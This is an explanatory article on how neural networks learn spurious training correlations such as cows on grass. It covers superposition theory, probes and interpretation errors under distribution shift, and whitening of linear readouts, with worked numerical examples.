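# Internal representations that encode training correlations and break under distribution shift

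## Features, correlations and what it means for one to break

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers by gradually reducing the program's error on a collection of examples. Some things in any such collection occur together. For example, cows often appear on grass, and X-rays from one hospital's machine may show pneumonia more often because that hospital treats many pneumonia patients. The network learns these correlations along with whatever its makers wanted it to learn. They do little harm while they hold, but the network may give wrong answers when they no longer do. A person who has labelled some part of the network's inner workings may also find that the label was accurate only for the old examples.

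In a real hospital case, a network detected pneumonia well in scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital from clues such as a metal token on the scan, and it used the local rate of pneumonia to make its predictions. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped this failure with many like it as "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

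The phenomenon was already known by several names. Machine learning researchers called it "dataset bias" or the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Psychologists who study animals called it "unintended cue learning", and education researchers called it "surface learning". The 2020 paper supplied a common vocabulary, but not everyone adopted it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) still found separate communities working on the same failure and citing mostly their own work.

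### The numbers inside, and four ways to read them

When a network processes a photograph, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers are the network's representation of the photograph. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in them, such as furriness or the presence of grass.

Often a feature corresponds to a direction. The list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, where shifting the point one way makes the photograph count as furrier and shifting it back makes it count as less furry. In the classic example, subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman", so a single direction encodes gender. This pattern is common but not universal. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list exceptions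 (language models arrange the days of the week in a circle) and argue that any such claim holds only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and test dataset. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of king-and-queen puzzles on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Directions can also overlap, because a network may store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

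The readout turns a representation into an answer. It is usually one final layer that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the weight is +2 on a "horns" direction and −3 on a "hump" direction, a photograph with horns and no hump scores +2, and the network answers "cow".

A probe does the same arithmetic, but a researcher fits it afterwards to find out whether the activations contain some property. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" and "white stone" were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. A concept vector is similar to a probe but cruder. It is a direction computed from examples with and without a named concept, for instance by subtracting the average activations for plain fabrics from those for striped ones. Researchers often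 grade such tools by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A sparse autoencoder is a second model, trained to rebuild the first model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. A person labels each unit, or latent, only after training, by looking at the inputs that activate it. One latent in a small language model responded to words beginning with "w". Another, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge. These dictionaries have trouble with features that occur together. Even in a good dictionary, a label depends on which inputs the person looked at.

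### A thousand photographs

A hypothetical set of photographs contains 500 of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand; of the camels, 475 stand on sand and 25 on grass. A rule could classify each photograph by the ground alone, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel".

| Group | Training photographs | Balanced test | Ground rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 250 | right |
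| Cow on sand | 25 | 250 | wrong |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 250 | right |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 250 | wrong |

The rule gets 950 of the 1,000 training examples right, or 95%. On the balanced set it gets 500 right, which is chance accuracy, and on cows standing on sand it gets none right. The animal's shape is the core feature because it determines the answer in every setting of interest. The ground is a spurious feature because it predicts the answer in the training data but not in every other setting. The rule is called a shortcut because it relies on the ground.

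Testing the rule on new photographs from the same source would not expose the problem. These photographs are in-distribution, meaning they share the training set's statistics, so the rule would score about 95% on them too. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by position, so it passed the ordinary test but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. Only out-of-distribution data, which comes from a source with different statistics, could distinguish the rule it had learned from the intended one.

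High average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group of examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, grouped examples by each combination of label and spurious feature, and reported worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model did worst. In their bird dataset, Waterbirds, most waterbirds are pasted onto water backgrounds and most landbirds onto land; only 56 of 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test pictures but only 60.0% in its worst group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models and found that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other useful measures, such as precision in the worst class.

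The field's stock example involves cows and camels. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed three cow pictures with the tags that a commercial service gave them. The service tagged a cow on a pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence. It tagged a picture of one by the sea with "water" and "beach" but no animal, and another with "mammal" but not "cow". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment about a network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) mistakenly described it as an experiment that Beery and colleagues had run. Their actual experiments used wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and the error rate rose from 19% at familiar locations to 41% at new ones.

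### Correlation shift and its neighbours

Correlation shift is a change, between training and use, in how often two features occur together. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, set it apart from diversity shift, where the new data contain things that training never showed or lack things that it did. They also gave each a number. Write *p* for frequencies in training and *q* for frequencies in use, *z* for the value of a feature that does not determine the label, and *y* for the label. For a feature with a handful of separate values, correlation shift is

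$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}\bigl|\,p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\,\bigr|$$

where the first sum runs over values that occur in both settings. In the cow data, half of all photographs show grass, before and after balancing. The share of cows among the grass pictures drops from 0.95 to 0.5, and the share of camels rises by as much. Each kind of ground therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.9, and half the total is 0.45. Reverse the correlation outright, so that 95% of cows stand on sand, and the figure doubles to 0.9. Move every animal onto snow and the correlation shift is zero while diversity shift takes its maximum value of 1.

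The distinction matters in practice because most of the special training methods that Ye and colleagues tested beat ordinary training on no more than one of the two kinds of dataset. They also classed the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues as an example of diversity shift, so the paper that people cite most for cows on beaches mainly measured diversity shift rather than a broken correlation.

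Spurious correlation is easy to distinguish from class imbalance, in which camels become rare, and from what Yang and colleagues call attribute imbalance, in which sand becomes rare for both animals alike. Covariate shift is harder to separate. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. The cow example seems to fit, since a cow on sand is still a cow, and Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, accordingly treat spurious correlation as arising from a change in the mix of groups. But although the correct label for a whole photograph stays the same, the probability of each label given only the ground changes, and this is the change that affects a network that reads only the ground.

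### Why the shortcut pays while it lasts

Relying on a spurious correlation is usually reasonable on the training data. Suppose the network can judge an animal's shape correctly 90% of the time, because some pictures are blurry, while the ground indicates the right animal 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. When shape and ground disagree, the ground is right about twice as often (0.95 × 0.10 against 0.90 × 0.05). The most accurate policy is to follow the ground every time, which scores 95%, compared with 90% for shape alone. On balanced photographs, the same policy falls to 50%, while shape alone would still score 90%.

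A model can rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature is not noisy. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression in which the label depends only on the core feature. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replaced the core feature with an unrelated one and measured how far the output still followed the original label. In their illustration, a truck replaces a boat in front of a blue background, and the original label is "boat". Without a penalty on large weights, the expected reliance is zero. Practitioners add such a penalty because it often lowers error on new data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error falls in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty.

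In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method from Arjovsky and colleagues that penalises reliance on cues whose link to the label varies between data sources. They used three text datasets and three ways for a correlation to arise. In photos of cows, for example, the label can produce the cue (a photographer who sees a cow fits a green filter), a common cause can produce both (the climate decides which animals people keep and what grows there), or selection can create the correlation (an editor discards photos of cows that are not on grass). In all nine combinations, invariant risk minimisation was less accurate than ordinary training while the correlation held, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, and more accurate when it flipped, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A complete flip is about the harshest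 test possible, so milder changes would presumably bring smaller gains.

Keeping a spurious feature is sometimes better, even under distribution shift. In simulations in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), keeping the feature gave lower error when the disturbance affected a different input, while dropping it gave lower error when a large disturbance affected the feature itself. Some of these disturbances had the same observable effect on the inputs, so the inputs alone were not enough to determine which policy to choose.

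### Three places where a correlation can sit

The animal's shape, *s*, is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the ground, *g*, is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Three networks, all trained on the thousand photographs, can fail in different ways.

The failure can also lie in the network's features. Suppose the first network keeps only the sum *s* + *g*. A cow on grass gives +2 and a camel on sand −2, but a cow on sand and a camel on grass both give 0. The two features are entangled, meaning no readout can use one without the other. Any readout must give the two groups at 0 the same label, so it gets 97.5% in training but misclassifies every photograph in one of them. Refitting the readout on balanced photographs does not help. The network has to compute something new, which requires further training on other data or with another objective.

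In the second network, the correlation sits in the readout. The network keeps *s* and *g* as separate numbers, but its readout computes 0.2*s* + 0.8*g*, so a cow on sand scores −0.6 and is labelled "camel". Its answers look just like those of the ground rule, but it is much easier to fix. Because it still represents shape separately, the readout weights can be refitted on balanced photographs without changing the rest of the network. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of results in which refitting the last layer worked remarkably well, along with some in which it fell short. Success suggests that the correlation was in the readout, but a shortfall is harder to interpret because it could also come from too few balanced examples.

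The break can also be in the interpreter's tool or label. The third network keeps both numbers, but its readout uses only *s*, so it classifies every photograph correctly. Suppose a researcher computes a concept vector for "cow" by subtracting the average camel from the average cow. The vector has a shape component of 2 and, because the researcher used the same lopsided photographs, a ground component of 1.8. Along this vector, an ordinary cow on grass scores 3.8, an empty meadow 1.8, and a cow on sand 0.2, so the meadow scores nine times as high as the cow on sand. Recomputing the vector from balanced photographs brings its ground component to zero, and the network doesn't need retraining.

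The data used to interpret a network can also have different correlations from the data used to train it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test in which a cue appeared in 10% of positive and 90% of negative training examples, so a model should treat it as evidence for "negative". In the examples given to the interpretation tool, the cue appeared in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. A tool that relies on correlations in those examples can wrongly conclude that the cue pushes the model towards "positive".

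When a correlation changes, a feature can fail in the sense that decisions based on it go wrong, and the human interpretation of the feature can also fail. Either can happen without the other. In the third network, the features were sound but the researcher's interpretation of them was wrong. In the second network, someone might find the direction for *g* and label it "grass". That label would remain correct for every photograph, including those in which the network misidentifies the animal.

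### What each kind of evidence can show

The most common finding is a drop in accuracy under correlation shift. This shows that something in the system relied on the correlation, but not whether the fault lies in the features or the readout, and it doesn't test anyone's interpretation of the features. Finding the correlation in the training data is even weaker evidence, because the trained model may not exploit every correlation present, a distinction that *UNMASK* (2026) draws.

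Theory can establish what must happen under stated assumptions, and sometimes that no method could do better, but whether a working network meets those assumptions has to be measured. Experiments with a planted correlation give the strongest evidence about cause, because the experimenter knows which feature is core and can vary the correlation alone. However, a planted cue may be cleaner or stronger than anything in natural data. Observing systems trained on natural data shows what happens in practice, but the cause is harder to isolate because a new hospital or camera location changes many things at once, and nobody has a full list of the features involved.

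When a probe or sparse autoencoder fails a test, experimenters can tell whether the fault lies in the tool or the network only if they have an independent way to know what the network encodes. Interventions give the strongest evidence of what a network uses. Ablation removes a direction or latent to see what changes, and steering adds a direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. Training correlations can confound both methods. If the direction for "cow" also encodes grass, ablating it removes both, and experimenters cannot tell from the change in the network's answers which one it had been using.

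## Theory: why features that occur together are stored together

In theory, networks store features that occur together in a shared dimension mostly because a layer has a fixed number of dimensions, and the data usually contain many more features than that. Two features that nearly always appear together can share a dimension with almost no added error, as long as they keep appearing together. For example, a network might keep only the sum of a number for an animal's shape and a number for the ground beneath it. It then cannot distinguish a cow on sand from a camel on grass. Keeping the two numbers separate would be safer, but would take up another dimension.

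### Signal and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied about the simplest network that can run out of room. It is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. The input consists of $n$ feature values $f_1,\dots,f_n$, most of them zero on any one example. The compressed version $h$ has only $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$. Every feature has a direction $w_i$, and the network adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value:

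$$h=\sum_j f_j\,w_j$$

To read feature $i$ back, the network applies a readout whose weights are the entries of $w_i$ (the dot product of $h$ and $w_i$). It then adds a constant $b_i$ and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is a ReLU, a standard component of neural networks. Substituting the formula for $h$ gives

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\underbrace{\|w_i\|^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle\, f_j}_{\text{interference}}+b_i\Bigr)$$

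The first term is the feature's own signal. The second is interference, the sum over all other active features of each feature's value multiplied by the overlap between its direction and $w_i$. The overlap is zero when the two directions are at right angles, positive when the angle between them is smaller, and negative when it is larger. A space of $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so a network that gives directions to more than $m$ features will have some interference.

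The network stored more features than it had dimensions when it had the ReLU and the features were rarely active, but not when the ReLU was removed. One common arrangement put two features in exactly opposite directions. When one of them is active, it pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU removes the error. The arrangement fails only when both are active at once, which is unlikely if they are rare and independent.

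When features occurred together, training placed them at right angles if the network had enough room. With less room it placed them side by side, and with less still it merged them, so the network kept only their sum. Elhage and colleagues showed this merging with three pairs of features, where both members of a pair always switched on together. No pair merged when the features were active in fewer than about 5% of examples, and all three had merged by about 25%.

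### Two features in one dimension

In a simple example of the merged case, the network has a single dimension and two features, $f_1$ for "cow" and $f_2$ for "grass", each 1 when present and 0 when absent. The two always occur together in training, so the only inputs are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both features get the weight $1/\sqrt2$, and the constants are zero.

For a cow on grass, $h = 1/\sqrt2 + 1/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2$, and each reading is $\sqrt2 \times 1/\sqrt2 = 1$, so the network reconstructs the input exactly. Half of each reading is the feature's own signal, and the other half is interference from the other feature.

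For a cow on sand, the input is (1, 0), so $h = 1/\sqrt2$ and both readings are 0.5. The cow reading is half what it should be, and the meadow reading should be zero. An empty meadow, (0, 1), produces the same $h$, so here too no readout can tell the two apart. This problem did not show up on the training data, where the error was zero.

Other arrangements would have produced different errors. Suppose each feature is present in 10% of examples. The table gives the average squared error, summed over both features, when the two always occur together and when they occur independently.

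| Arrangement in one dimension | Always together | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, both weights $1/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0.09 |
| Cow only, grass always read as absent | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Opposite directions, weights +1 and −1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Training on the first kind of data favours merging because it gives zero error. If the correlation then disappears, the merged network makes four and a half times the error of the opposite arrangement, which training would have favoured if the features had been independent from the start. The opposite arrangement is just as dependent on its own training data. It represents a cow on grass as if neither were present, and its error rises tenfold when independent features begin to occur together.

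Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this theory, give a formula that covers any number of features. It applies to a readout without the ReLU and to features shifted so that their averages are zero. Leaving out a term for noise, the expected squared error is

$$R=\operatorname{tr}\bigl((M-I)\,\Sigma\,(M-I)^{\top}\bigr)$$

Here $M$ records how strongly each feature contributes to each reading, $I$ is what $M$ would be if every reading were perfect, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. The network's $M$ stays fixed after training, but $\Sigma$ depends on the data and can change. For the merged pair, with each feature scaled to a variance of 1, the formula reduces to $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between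 the two features. The error is 0 when they are perfectly correlated, 1 when they are uncorrelated and 2 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an error of 1 in all three cases. By this measure, merging is worse than dropping a feature only when the correlation is negative.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Two invented features that always occur together are an extreme case. In real text, thousands of words are correlated to varying degrees, and a network might treat most of the resulting interference as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this by training the toy autoencoder on real text instead of invented data. They used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words. Each of the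 roughly 1.6 million training examples is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that marks which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each feature is the presence of a word, so the features are known in advance, while the correlations come from real writing.

Their main claim is that interference can help. The argument starts with an autoencoder that has no ReLU. For such a network mathematicians have long known the best solution: the matrix of all overlaps, $P=W^{\top}W$, is a projector onto the $m$ directions in which the data vary most. A projector keeps the part of the input that lies along those directions and removes the rest. If the data vary in no more than $m$ directions, there is nothing to remove, and the network rebuilds every input exactly. Yet the signal term for feature $i$ supplies only $P_{ii}f_i$, and $P_{ii}$ is less than 1 whenever the feature shares its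 dimension. Interference has to supply the remainder:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}\,f_j=(1-P_{ii})\,f_i$$

The cow and the grass are the smallest example, with $P_{ii}=1/2$. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Real text varies in far more than $m$ directions, but a few of them account for much of the variation, so the equation holds approximately, with a residual error.

The equation also depends on the data having the correlations that shaped $P$. Prieto and colleagues note in a footnote that the network learns $P$ from its training sample, so interference will line up imperfectly with the signal on test examples whose correlations differ. This is the same problem as in the cow-on-sand example, but across 10,000 features. They don't measure the effect on text from a different source.

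A tight bottleneck is one of two conditions that push a network towards this kind of sharing. In a preliminary experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those of the months, the ReLU network reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs instead. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

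The other condition is weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If a network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature's direction needs a length of about 1, so the sum is roughly the number of features. The projector needs a sum of only $m$, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the sums are roughly 10,000 and 1,000, so weight decay favours the projector. On the Wikipedia data, words formed clear clusters by meaning (sports, proper names, verbs) at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 but returned with weight decay. Bombari and Mondelli found that a penalty on large weights increased reliance on a spurious feature in regression, which is consistent with this result, though they reached it differently.

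When features are stored together, the network's reconstruction of one word can depend on the words around it. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network only the word "Christmas", it reconstructed the word with a value of 0.2 instead of the correct 1. In 81% of the validation examples that contained "Christmas", the surrounding words brought the value closer to 1, and "December" was one of the main contributors. The effect was even stronger for the Beatles' surnames, which the network reconstructed reasonably well in context, explaining more than half of their variance, but hardly at all in isolation.

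A negative constant and the ReLU normally keep the network's output for "Christmas" at zero when only the words that usually accompany it, such as "December", are present, but they also weaken the output when "Christmas" appears among unusual words. A broken correlation therefore mostly causes this network to miss a word, whereas the hand-worked pair makes errors in both directions. The one-word input is a severe test, though, because every training example combined twenty lines of text, and a lone word is less like those examples than any input from a new collection of articles would be.

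### Is interference noise?

Researchers disagree about how to treat interference when they interpret a network. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe the connections that overlap creates between features as essentially noise, which makes the network's predictions worse or at least doesn't improve them, and they look for ways to filter it out. They present the note as an informal, early result. Most of their experiments use uncorrelated features, and they note in a short appendix that correlation complicates the picture. Their description fits the theory well for uncorrelated features, but a filter that removed all interference would also remove much of what the network uses to detect a word such as "Christmas".

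*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which arises between features that share space because they rarely or never occur together, from structural interference, which arises between features that share space because the data are organised that way. Under correlation shift, incidental interference does damage when features that used to occur separately start to occur together, and structural interference does damage when features that used to occur together stop doing so.

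The relevant structure can be wider than any one pair. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a simple model assigns to words on the basis of which words appear near each other. Such a model learns the dominant patterns in a table that compares how often each pair of words occurs together, $P_{ij}$, with how often chance would bring them together, $P_iP_j$:

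$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

A pair of words scores zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they occur together twice that often. For pairs of months, the score depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year. Karkada and colleagues proved that a table of scores with this property produces representations arranged in a circle. They found this circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

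They then removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. The circle of months still appeared in embeddings of moderate size. Many other words also vary with the season, and these still link January to February even when the two never share a sentence. This complicates the simple account, in which two features share space because they occur together. It also suggests that deleting the examples where two features occur together may do little to separate them if many other features still connect them.

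### How co-occurrence could produce a direction for truth

Besides pushing existing features together, correlation can lead a network to compute a feature that would otherwise be useless. Large language models often have a direction that separates true statements from false ones, across subjects as different as arithmetic and geography. Nobody labels their training text as true or false, so the direction must have another explanation.

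Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A model that has just read that the moon landing was a hoax can therefore better predict that the next claim will be about a flat Earth. They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false. If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair would be false 0.044% of the time. In pairs from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often. This supports the proposal only indirectly, because such annotations mark events that an article presents as not having happened, which is different from the article making false claims.

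To isolate the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues built a miniature language in which every text has four words: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. For example, "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator picks both at random. A model that has memorised the facts can predict the second attribute better if it knows which kind of text it is reading. With a very large vocabulary, the gain is the entropy of a biased coin,

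$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which is a full bit when half the texts are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The network obtains this information by a kind of subtraction. It retrieves the memorised attribute when it processes the first subject, then subtracts the attribute that actually appears in the text. The two largely cancel if the text is true, leaving a smaller remainder than if it is false. A later step, layer normalisation, rescales every list of activations to the same length. When the remainder is small, this rescaling amplifies everything else in the list, including the network's prediction of the second attribute, so the network is more confident after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in their simplest model a straight boundary can separate true from false texts only after normalisation.

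Trained versions followed the same two-stage course. When 99% of texts were true, a one-layer network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. With 99.9% true texts, it appeared later. When every text was true, it did not appear in this fully trained version, although a more restricted model still developed one. Small networks trained on pairs of ordinary English statements, both true or both false, went through the same two stages.

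Results from Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on natural text, fit the proposal. Putting two false sentences before a factual one lowered the probability of the correct completion by a factor of about 4.5, compared with putting true sentences there. Steering the model with a concept vector for truth tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Neither result shows that the direction arose in Llama the way it did in the miniature language, and Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably not the only route to such a direction.

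In the miniature language, the truth direction itself is sound, because it reflects whether a statement matches what the network has memorised. The network then takes a shortcut by treating one false statement as evidence that another will follow. When a correct fact appears after false statements, that correlation breaks and the model's confidence in the fact drops. "Truth" here means only agreement with the attribute that was most frequent in training. Its meaning may be even less stable in longer exchanges. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports directions for factuality that reversed partway through.

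### From small autoencoders to large models

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and most of the evidence since then comes from small networks. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and found the same clusters and the same circle of months. But the transformer's task was to list the words that had already appeared in a passage, which is similar to what the autoencoder does and very different from writing text.

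The effect weakens as a network gains dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues added dimensions to their Wikipedia network, the months moved towards right angles, while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped. A large model has thousands of dimensions, but it also has far more features to store, so its size alone doesn't determine whether a given pair overlaps. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give an example with a million features, of which 100 are active at a time. Searching for the best sparse explanation of each input could recover the features from about 920 dimensions, but a single linear readout for all inputs would need about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096. They also show that a linear probe can be perfect on the combinations of features it was fitted to and then fail on new ones.

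Overlap between features is also poor evidence that they occur together. According to Shi and colleagues, two features in one dimension can both end up with weights near $1/\sqrt2$ even when they are independent, provided that both are important and often active. Similarly, a network trained to add numbers modulo 113 arranges them in a circle, although no two numbers co-occur more than any others. Prieto and colleagues attribute the circle to the task, because the calculation requires the sines and cosines that form it.

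A network can arrange features sensibly without representing each one well. In the Wikipedia network, words whose presence was poorly recovered, with less than 30% of their variance explained, were still in the right clusters because the network had placed them according to the words they occurred with. Someone who saw astronomy terms clustered on a map of those directions could easily conclude that the network detects each of them.

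Even a confirmed overlap doesn't show that a large model makes mistakes, because its later layers may filter out the interference or never use the feature. A network can also make mistakes without overlap, since it may rely on the grass just because that was easier to learn.

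## Theory: why learning favours the shortcut, and what no method can separate

Even a network with enough capacity to encode the animal and the ground separately may learn to rely on the ground, because ordinary training tends to settle on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn. Researchers call this simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, by Shah and colleagues in 2020. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify every image. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the vehicle did not change their predictions, and neither larger networks nor several standard training remedies helped.

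Researchers define "simple" in many ways. For a linear readout, one definition leads to an exact account of the bias.

### What a large feature costs

Holstege and colleagues study a readout or probe fitted on activations that stay fixed. Let $x_i$ be the activations for example $i$, with averages subtracted, and let the label $y_i$ be +1 or −1. The margin $y_i\,w^\top x_i$ is the score in favour of the right answer. The max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

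$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^\top x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a readout, converges to the same direction if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly and the penalty on large weights is zero or near zero.

A feature with large values needs only a small weight to reach a given margin. If the ground takes the values +5 and −5, a weight of 0.2 gives a margin of 1, with a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. If the animal's shape takes the values +1 and −1, the same margin needs a weight of 1, with a penalty of 1. The penalty for using the ground is 25 times smaller, although the ground carries no more information about the label.

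To put this in general form, rotate the space so that its axes are uncorrelated, and let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the data along axis $k$. Then divide each axis by its standard deviation, so that every axis has a variance of 1. These are whitened coordinates. If $v_k$ is the weight on axis $k$ in these coordinates, the cost becomes

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

The ground has a variance of 25 and the shape has a variance of 1. If we treat them as uncorrelated, each needs $v=1$, and the formula again gives 1/25 for the ground and 1 for the shape. Practitioners usually keep a fixed penalty on the weights, which also involves dividing by $\lambda_k$, so the bias is present even when the penalty does not shrink to zero.

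A few cows on sand ought to rule out the ground, since it gets them wrong. They fail to do so when the readout can memorise them. Take ten photographs, nine with the usual ground and one of a cow on sand. Add a third input, lens glare, which has nothing to do with animals. It happens to be 5 in the cow on sand and in one cow on grass, and 0 in the other eight. (The example skips the subtraction of averages.) Both of these readouts give every photograph a margin of at least 1:

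| Readout | Shape weight | Ground weight | Glare weight | Sum of squared weights | Average squared margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly ground | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.17 | 1.61 |

The max-margin rule selects the second readout because it has the smallest weights of any that fit the training data. This readout uses the glare to classify the one exception correctly. A new cow on sand, without glare, scores 1/6 − 5/6 = −0.67, so the readout classifies it as a camel.

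Whitening the data before fitting changes which readout has the smallest penalty. A readout's penalty is then proportional to its average squared margin, shown in the last column of the table. No margin may be below 1, so the lowest possible average is 1, and only the shape-only readout reaches it. The glare weight that raised the margin of the cow on sand also raised one ordinary photograph's margin to 2.67, which increases the penalty after whitening.

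### How much whitening helps

Holstege and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with 1,000 training examples, a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size 5 that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The remaining inputs were noise. As in the example of the ten photographs, ordinary logistic regression classified most training examples by the spurious feature and fitted the exceptions with noise, so it failed on test data where the spurious feature was useless. After whitening, test accuracy was almost perfect, even in the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise inputs than training examples. When there were more noise inputs than examples, whitening still did much better than no whitening.

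Holstege and colleagues also proved a limit for ever larger datasets in which the noise inputs outnumber the examples by a fixed ratio. With the settings of the synthetic test, the limit is a typical contribution of about 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the spurious one. The method works less well when there are nearly as many examples as noise inputs, because plain whitening then inflates directions that hardly vary. To address this, Holstege and colleagues use a corrected estimate of the variances.

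Whitening had mixed results on standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Standardisation, which rescales each activation separately but leaves the correlations between them, scored 23.6 points lower than whitening, which was worse than leaving the activations unchanged. Whitening also helped on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and the spurious feature is a negation word. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a "simple" feature in their sense, and that a readout may need it to do the task. When they added whitening to methods that already correct the readout, it helped mainly on Waterbirds, and it lowered one method's result on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

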